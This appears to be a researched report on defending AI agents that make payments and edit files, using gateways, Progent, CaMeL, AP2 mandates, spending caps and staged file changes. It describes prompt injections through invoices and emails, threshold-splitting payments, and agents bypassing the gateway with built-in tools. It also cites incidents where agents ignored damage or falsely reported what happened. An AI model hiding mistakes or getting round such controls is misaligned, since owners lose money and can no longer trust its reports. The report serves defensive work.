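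In a second test, 15 models faced eight attack scenarios, five times each. Fourteen models completed the test, and the share of scenarios in which a model never attempted the dangerous call ranged from 38% to 100%. The gateway took at most 0.03 milliseconds to decide and blocked every attempt. The set-up guaranteed that it would, because the attacker had a role that the rules barred from using the dangerous tools. The test still shows that a company can get the same protection from the gateway whichever model it uses.

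Checking the user's identity does little to stop a malicious invoice. The assistant reads the invoice while working for the owner, so the gateway applies the owner's permissions to whatever the invoice leads the assistant to do. The company still needs rules about payees and amounts.

### AgentDojo and the price of a payee list

AgentDojo, the benchmark that supplied the attacks replayed against Agent Step-Up, measures both sides of this trade-off. It has 97 user tasks in four simulated settings: banking, Slack messaging, travel booking, and office work with email, calendars and files. It scores each defence separately on the share of attacks that succeed and on *utility*, the share of user tasks the agent completes.

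Kodathala ran 20 combinations of task and attack from the banking set with two models, Fable 5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and allowed payments only to known payees. The gateway blocked seven calls caused by the attacks, but no attack had fully succeeded without it either. With the gateway, utility without attacks fell from 100% to 80% for both models. The whole drop came from blocking one legitimate payment to a new payee, so the percentage is based on very few tasks.

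On this test, the gateway reduced the amount of work completed without lowering the attack success rate. A company could lose less work by deferring payments to new payees instead of refusing them. The owner would then have to judge a few more requests, which may be acceptable if new suppliers are rare.

### Progent: rules that change during the task

Fixed rules suit an assistant that does the same job every week. For agents with more varied work, *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write the rules for each task. The rules cover tool names and arguments, and ordinary software enforces them.

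Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy permits only a search for that email. One task on the list is to post a summary of recent emails to Slack, so the model that writes the rules proposes adding tools for reading mail and posting to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model proposes restricting posts to that name. One of the recent emails then contains an injected instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. If the injection also fools the model that writes the rules, that model may propose allowing the agent to send email.

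Progent treats these updates differently according to whether they add permissions. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of tool calls that policy *P* allows. A new policy *P*′ is a *narrowing* if:

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

A logic solver checks this condition. Progent automatically applies updates that narrow the agent's permissions, such as the restriction to one Slack name. Every other update is an *expansion* and needs approval from a person or a rule set in advance. Expansions include both the useful update that added the Slack tool and the harmful one that would allow sending email.

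On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% while utility stayed about the same. In this test, Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically to represent a careless user. The first policy alone cut the rate to 2.5%, because the model wrote it before the agent had read anything an attacker could control. The rate fell to zero when a careful person reviewed the first policy and each expansion. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so users would receive few approval requests on similar tasks.

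Like MiniScope, Progent can't stop an attack that uses only the permissions a task needs. It examines only tool calls, so it also doesn't check the agent's written answer for false statements.

### CaMeL: tracking where data came from

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, prevents untrusted text from determining the agent's actions. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT*, it divides the work between two models. A *privileged* model sees the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A *quarantined* model extracts facts from untrusted material but has no tools. Ordinary software runs the plan and labels every value with its source and who may read it.

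The invoice assistant's plan might be to read the invoice, extract the supplier's name and the amount, look up the account on file and pay. Text in the invoice could lead the quarantined model to extract the wrong amount, but it could not add a step to the plan. Before paying, the software can apply a rule that the account number must come from the accounting system. If the number came from the invoice, the software refuses the payment, even if the number looks ordinary.

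CaMeL's check is stronger than a rule about the call alone because it also covers how the agent obtained each argument. But the company must rebuild its agent around CaMeL, while Progent can sit between an existing agent and its tools. CaMeL also does not guarantee that the data are true. The amount still comes from the invoice, so the company needs a limit or a matching purchase order. *CaMeLoT* also checks the whole plan before any tool runs, so it can enforce the order of steps, such as approval before payment.

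When Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5 on all 97 AgentDojo tasks without attacks, it completed 49. CaMeL's rules blocked at least 17 of the others, although every task was legitimate, and many more failed because the plan did not do what the user wanted. Nikolaou and colleagues did not run Haiku without CaMeL, so the result does not show how many tasks the model would have completed alone.

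CaMeL's protection may also have gaps. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) compares a mathematically defined agent with CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks and reports holes in CaMeL's control of information. It also finds that some kinds of task could run only with weaker defences.

### Tasks that need a change of plan

AgentDojo favours defences that fix the plan or the permissions early. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, found that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after seeing new information. All 60 tasks in their own benchmark require this. Each also includes a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page that asks the user to log in first, so a defence that ignores every outside instruction will fail. The tasks take 7.1 steps on average, about twice as many as AgentDojo's.

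Li and colleagues report that CaMeL, nearly perfect on AgentDojo, lost most of its usefulness on these tasks because it relies on its initial plan. Progent also completed far fewer tasks, since writing accurate rules is harder with more tools. In November, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution Under Fire*, repeated the comparison with GPT-4o-mini:

| Defence | Tasks completed without attacks | Successful attacks |
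|---|---|---|
| None | 27 of 60 | 282 of 560 |
| Progent | 3 of 60 | 66 of 560 |
| CaMeL | 0 of 60 | 0 of 560 |

CaMeL's zero in the last column is weak evidence of security here, because an agent that completes nothing is very hard to attack. GPT-4o-mini is an old and weak model, and a current one would probably write better plans and rules. The Progent figures also need some caution, because Wang and colleagues recorded 510 successful attacks with Progent and 180 with no defence when they used another model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. This is hard to explain for a system that can only block calls.

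Other defences have let agents complete more of their tasks. Wang and colleagues' own system completed 28 of the 60 tasks and let through 17 attacks. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that learns from an agent's earlier legitimate runs and blocks actions that do not fit them. On AgentDojo and Li and colleagues' benchmark combined, it blocked 94.3% of the injections that would have succeeded and allowed about 95% of legitimate runs. These results suggest that a defence can stop attacks without preventing so much legitimate work, but both teams tested their own systems, and Wang and colleagues had developed theirs on the benchmark they used to test it.

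The loss of completed work depends heavily on how predictable the job is. The invoice assistant reads, looks up and pays in much the same way each time, so fixed rules should rarely block it. A general assistant that finds its next step on a web page would lose much more, and its users might turn the gateway off.

### Four conditions for the guarantee

A gateway can enforce its rules on every call only if the agent has no other route to the service. Kodathala tested two agent runtimes that still had their built-in tools for commands, files and the web. The models used those tools to carry out the sensitive action and never contacted the gateway. aiAuthZ includes a program that checks an agent's settings for tools that could bypass the gateway in this way. A stronger measure is to put the agent on a network whose only exit is the gateway. Credential custody also helps, because a call that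 bypasses the gateway then has no token.

The gateway must also translate each call correctly. If the bank connector overlooks a field that can name a second payee, no rule will check that field. A related fault occurred in the OBPE experiment, where the mock service mishandled combined search conditions in 116 trials of the main comparison. In 65 of those trials, it returned a broader set of records than it should have. Leaving out all 116 barely changed the results, but in real use such a fault could expose records.

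Translation is harder when a service does not describe its responses. Millstone and colleagues cite a survey of 1,856 MCP tools in which only 234 declared the structure of their output. Translation is harder still for agents that click and type in a browser, because a rule about mouse clicks means little. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, which instead checks the requests the browser sends to websites, where a click on a "pay" button becomes a request with a recognisable purpose.

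The rules have to be right. Software can find rules that contradict each other or can never apply, but it can't determine whether the company meant to allow what a rule permits. The company also needs to review its rules when a service changes, because a new operation or field may need its own rule.

The gateway itself must be secure because it holds the credentials and the rules. An attacker who takes it over gains everything the company has kept from its agents. The company should restrict who can change the gateway and give it credentials no broader than its agents need. The gateway should also fail closed, blocking any call it cannot check, even though a fault can then delay the week's payments.

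Even if all four conditions hold, a series of permitted calls can add up to something the company would have refused. The example policy would let the invoice assistant pay supplier A €4,800 twenty times in a day. To prevent that, the gateway would have to keep a reliable record of earlier payments and check each new one against it, which the released version of OBPE does not do.

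## Caps, payment mandates and undo

Sixteen payments of €4,800 to a listed supplier would take €76,800 from an account holding €80,000. A limit on total payments would restrict the loss even if every payment passed the gateway's checks. The company can also make some of the agent's actions reversible.

### Working out the maximum loss

Suppose the company lets the assistant make payments of up to €500 on its own and sends larger ones, such as the €4,800 invoice, to the owner's phone. The bank accepts at most five of these unattended payments a day, and the owner would notice a fraud within two days. The most the assistant can lose without the owner's approval is:

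maximum loss = cap per payment × payments per day × days to detection

€500 × 5 × 2 = €5,000

Without these limits, a hijacked assistant could lose the whole €80,000. The calculation assumes that an attacker uses every permitted payment, so it does not depend on how well the model resists attacks. The actual loss would often be smaller.

| Arrangement | Maximum loss |
|---|---|
| €500 cap, five payments a day, two days to detection | €5,000 |
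| The owner checks the account every day | €2,500 |
| Nobody checks for four days over a long weekend | €10,000 |
| €500 cap, but no limit on the number of payments | €80,000 |

The bank or a gateway can enforce the cap and the limit on the number of payments, but the time to detection is only an estimate. An assistant that can delete mail could delete the bank's email alerts, so the owner should check the account in the bank's own app.

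If a daily cap resets at midnight, an attacker who starts just before midnight can use three days' allowances within 48 hours and take €7,500. Applying the cap to payments made in the previous 24 hours keeps the 48-hour maximum at €5,000.

Tight limits delay some genuine payments. If eight small invoices fall due on the same day, three of them have to wait or go to the owner.

### Why a threshold needs a running total

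An approval threshold for each payment does not limit the total. If payments under €500 go through without the owner's approval and there is no cap on their sum, an attacker can take €9,980 in twenty payments of €499. A single payment of €9,980 would have needed the owner's approval. Kodathala and colleagues call this *threshold splitting*.

The remedy is to add each new payment to the total for the period before deciding whether to allow it. With a limit of €2,500 a day, five payments of €499 come to €2,495, so a sixth needs approval.

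The program that totals the agent's payments must be outside the agent's control. It must count payments across all the agent's sessions, or a hijacked agent could get a new allowance by starting a new session. It must also update the total before it checks the next payment, because two requests that arrive together might otherwise both pass.

The researchers' gateway, ASU, by default limits a user's agents to five actions or $200 in spending per 600 seconds, not counting read-only actions. To exceed either limit, the agents need a new approval from the user; a standing permission is not enough. In their tests, payment splitting succeeded every time without the limit and never with it.

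A ten-minute spending limit works better against a sudden burst than against slow theft. A day has 144 ten-minute periods, so an agent that spread out its payments could spend up to $28,800 a day if no other rule required approval. A company that uses ASU for payments should therefore add a daily or monthly limit.

### What a user signs in AP2

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced in 2025, records an agent's spending limits in signed documents that a shop and a payment company can check. Version 0.2, from April 2026, added support for purchases made while the user is away.

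AP2 is for shopping, so suppose the invoice assistant also orders the company's printer toner. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two kinds of mandate. A *checkout mandate* covers what the agent may buy, and a *payment mandate* covers how it may pay. Each has an *open* form, which sets limits before the agent has chosen anything, and a *closed* form for a specific purchase.

| Mandate | Open form | Closed form | Who checks it |
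|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout | Acceptable items, quantities and shops | The exact basket | The shop |
| Payment | Limits on amount, payee, card and dates | The exact amount, payee and card | The company that issues the payment credential, the card network if there is one, and the shop's payment processor |

If the owner is present for the purchase, they approve the closed mandates directly. If not, the process has more steps:

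1. The assistant drafts open mandates for one toner cartridge of either of two models, from either of two shops, for up to €120.
2. A *trusted surface*, which is an approval screen run by ordinary code and not by a language model, shows these limits to the owner. The owner proves who they are and agrees, and the trusted surface signs the mandates. They include the assistant's public key, so another agent cannot use them.
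3. Later, the assistant fills a basket at one of the shops. The shop signs a checkout that lists the items and the price.
4. The assistant writes closed mandates for this checkout and signs them with its own private key. Both contain a hash of the checkout, so they are not valid for any other basket.
5. The *credential provider*, the company that supplies the payment details, checks the payment mandates against the owner's limits and issues a token for the purchase. The shop checks the checkout mandates, and its payment processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout.
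6. The shop and the payment processor return signed receipts.

An open mandate works as both an approval and a narrow credential. The owner approves it on a screen the agent does not control, and the shop and the payment companies enforce its limits. If the owner signs the mandate before the agent reads any product pages, text on those pages cannot widen the limits.

The drawback is that the owner never sees the final basket. A dishonest shop could charge €120 for a cartridge that normally costs €70 and still stay within the mandate. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, a shop that is unsure what the owner wanted can refuse to proceed until the owner returns to approve the purchase.

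The agent also drafts the limits, so the owner has to notice if a prompt injection has loosened them. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi et al., 2026) concludes that valid signatures alone do not ensure that a purchase reflects what the user intended.

The signature can be made with the user's own credential or by a company that provides the agent. If the company signs, the shop has to trust that the company asked the user.

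### Tests of AP2's limits

AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines limits on the amount, payee, card and date of a payment, on how often the agent may pay, and on the total budget. Kodathala and colleagues tested Google's reference code for version 0.2 and published the results in October 2026.

The limits on individual payments blocked every attack the researchers tried. The amount is a single whole number, so an attacker cannot add a second figure to cancel it out. The code matches payees by an identifier, so giving a stranger's account a familiar name does not redirect the money. Attempts to change a payee or currency that the user had fixed in advance also failed.

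The budget worked only if the *integrator*, the company building AP2 into its product, stored earlier spending and supplied it to the check. Without that record, two payments that were each within the budget both passed, even if their total exceeded it. Under the specification, checking a budget requires tracking past payments, so an integrator who leaves this out has not followed it. The agent is also not supposed to reuse an open mandate while an earlier purchase is pending, but a hijacked agent could ignore that rule, so whoever checks the mandate has to keep the record.

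The other weakness was in the sample approval screen, which shows the payee's name although the limit applies to the identifier. Merchants choose their own names, so two different merchants could look the same to the user. The sample also doesn't handle very long names or invisible characters. An integrator can fix these problems by building a better screen, and neither weakness breaks the signed mandate itself.

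Integrators should also check their units. The specification defines the maximum amount in whole cents, but the example beside the definition is 100.50. If one company writes a €120 limit as 12,000, meaning cents, and another reads the number as euros, the limit becomes €12,000.

### How far the payment schemes have got

AP2 has had little visible use. When Aviv and colleagues studied it in August 2026, they found no complete public deployment to test, so they built their own. AP2 mandates are an optional extension of the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a standard for shopping through agents, and work only if both the business and the agent's platform support the extension.

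The card networks have their own schemes. *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* (Birch, 2026) reports that Visa announced live purchases by agents in July. Mastercard has published a specification called Verifiable Intent, which records what a user authorised as a chain of signed limits.

These schemes do not yet work well together. In September, Ant International, Visa and Mastercard were working to make their agent protocols compatible (McConvey, 2026, *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*). EMVCo, the card industry's technical standards body, was still developing a way for companies involved in a payment to see what the customer had authorised (PYMNTS, 2026, *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments*). There probably won't be a single winning standard, according to PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026), so merchants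 who wait for one may wait a long time.

Birch cites Meta as saying that shopping was the most common use of its Muse agent, with purchases averaging more than $200. Those sales show demand for shopping agents, but they do not show that anyone signed a mandate before the agent bought something.

It is also unclear how much a mandate helps a customer get money back. The signed mandates and receipts can show what each party saw, but AP2 leaves the rules for settling disputes to others. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) calls the protocol "no help" in its headline when an agent buys something the user did not approve. A customer who signed loose limits could document an unwanted purchase and still not get a refund.

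AP2 suits the invoice assistant's toner purchases better than its invoice payments. Its documentation describes support for cards first, with bank transfers planned. It also requires a seller that can sign a checkout, which a supplier who emails a PDF invoice cannot do. The company can get similar limits on its transfers from the bank, if the bank offers them, or from a gateway that keeps a running total.

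### Four ways to undo an action

Caps work for money because it is easy to count. They are less useful for files and records, where one deletion can destroy years of work. For these, the company can let the agent act but keep a way to reverse the result.

| Method | How it works | What the agent must be unable to do |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed deletion | The service marks data as deleted but erases it only after a set period | Shorten the delay or erase the data early |
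| Staged changes | The agent's changes stay in a separate area until a person accepts them | Accept its own changes |
| Snapshots | The system records its state at one moment and can return to it | Delete or alter the snapshots |
| Separate backups | Another copy exists in a different account or at a different site | Reach the copy with any credential it can find |

Delayed deletion, such as Railway's 48-hour delay, is usually the simplest to use because the user only has to cancel the deletion in time. It does not help if the agent overwrites data instead of deleting it, whereas snapshots and backups cover both cases.

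Restoring an old copy can also destroy good work. Suppose the assistant damages one supplier's record on Monday, and on Wednesday the company restores the whole accounting system from Sunday's backup. The company recovers the record but loses every correct entry made since the backup. Full backups are better kept for large mistakes, since small ones are better undone using a history of individual changes.

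### How often the damage was permanent

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, which first appeared in April 2026, shows how often people had no way to undo what an agent had done. Of its 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 describe demonstrated attacks, and 83 describe weaknesses without demonstrated harm.

Among the cases of harm and the attacks, 44% involved agents writing or overwriting files, 39% involved deletion and 17% involved leaked secrets. Where the outcome was known, 40% of cases were not fully recoverable, including 23% in which everything affected was lost. A further 29% took substantial effort to repair, and 31% were easy to repair.

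These percentages probably overstate how often an ordinary mistake is permanent, because people are more likely to report a serious loss. The cases are still a good reason not to rely on the agent to report its own mistakes. In 68% of those where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, and in another 11% it gave a false account of what had happened.

Programmers often rely on Git, which records the history of a project's files in an ordinary folder that an agent can delete or overwrite. Git also doesn't record files outside the project, which were involved in 42% of the cases.

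### A filesystem that stages changes

YoloFS, a Linux filesystem built for the study, keeps the history where the agent cannot change it. A *filesystem* is the part of an operating system that stores and retrieves files, so it handles every file change, whichever command the agent uses.

When an agent edits or deletes a file, YoloFS stages the change. The agent sees the new version, but the real file stays as it was until the user accepts the change. YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent which files the command changed, so the agent can return to an earlier snapshot if something looks wrong. At the end, the user reviews all the remaining changes together.

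A snapshot cannot undo a leak once an agent has read a password and sent it somewhere, so YoloFS checks sensitive reads before they happen. By default, it asks the user before the agent opens files in the home directory but outside the project. It refuses the request if nobody answers in time.

The researchers tested YoloFS with Claude Code on 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command did hidden damage, such as a code formatter that also deleted documentation. They also ran 112 routine file tasks.

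| | Claude Code | Claude Code with YoloFS | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 tasks with hidden damage | Damage in 10, asked the user in 1 | Agent reversed the damage in 8, changes left for the user to review in 3 | Asked the user in all 11 |
| Routine tasks completed | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| User decisions per routine task | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Codex did as well as YoloFS on routine tasks. In the 11 damaging tasks, however, Codex's approval prompts showed the command but not its hidden effect, so a user could easily have said yes. With YoloFS, no real file changed in any of the 11 tasks before the user's review.

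Three of those results depend on a user reviewing the changes, which the experiment did not test. In one, a script copied the source code to another folder and deleted the original. The agent accepted this as a normal part of deployment, and a user in a hurry might too. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so unexpected changes were easier to spot than in a large project.

The eight successful reversals are better evidence about accidents than about attacks, because the agent was trying to do the task properly. A hijacked agent would have no reason to reverse its own damage, so the user would have to find all of it, though staging would still give them the chance to do so.

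YoloFS covers only files on the user's own machine. It would not have staged the deletion of PocketOS's database, which happened through Railway's API, and it cannot recall an email or a bank transfer.

### Effects that cannot be undone

The right control depends on what the company could do after a mistake.

| Effect | What the company can do afterwards | Most useful control |
|---|---|---|
| Changed or deleted file | Restore the earlier version | Let the agent work, then review staged changes |
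| Deleted cloud database | Cancel the deletion or restore a backup | A deletion delay, and a backup the agent cannot reach |
| Changed supplier bank details | Restore the old details, but not money already sent to the new account | Approval before the change takes effect |
| Completed payment | Ask for the money back, perhaps without success | Caps, a running total and approval of larger payments |
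| Sent message | Send a correction | A list of permitted recipients, and a delay or approval before sending |
| Disclosed data | Replace a leaked password, but not recall a customer list | Narrow read access, and approval before data leaves the company |

Prior approval is most valuable for the actions in the lower rows. For those in the upper rows, the company can skip most approval requests to the owner, provided that someone reviews the changes while the old version still exists.

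A delay can make some of the irreversible actions reversible for a while. An outgoing message held for ten minutes is still a draft that a person can delete. If the bank holds each unattended payment for a day, and the owner can cancel it but the assistant cannot release it early, the maximum loss falls:

cap per payment × payments per day × (days to detection − days held)

€500 × 5 × (2 − 1) = €2,500

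A two-day hold would bring the figure to zero if the owner notices within two days. Suppliers would get their money later, so the company would have to start payments earlier or ask the owner to approve urgent ones.

The gateway needs to limit data before the agent reads it, but repeated calls can get around a per-call limit, just as repeated small payments can get around a payment threshold. The example gateway policy returns at most 20 supplier records per call. An assistant that can page through a list of 500 suppliers can collect all of them in 25 calls. The gateway therefore needs to keep a running total for records as well as for money.
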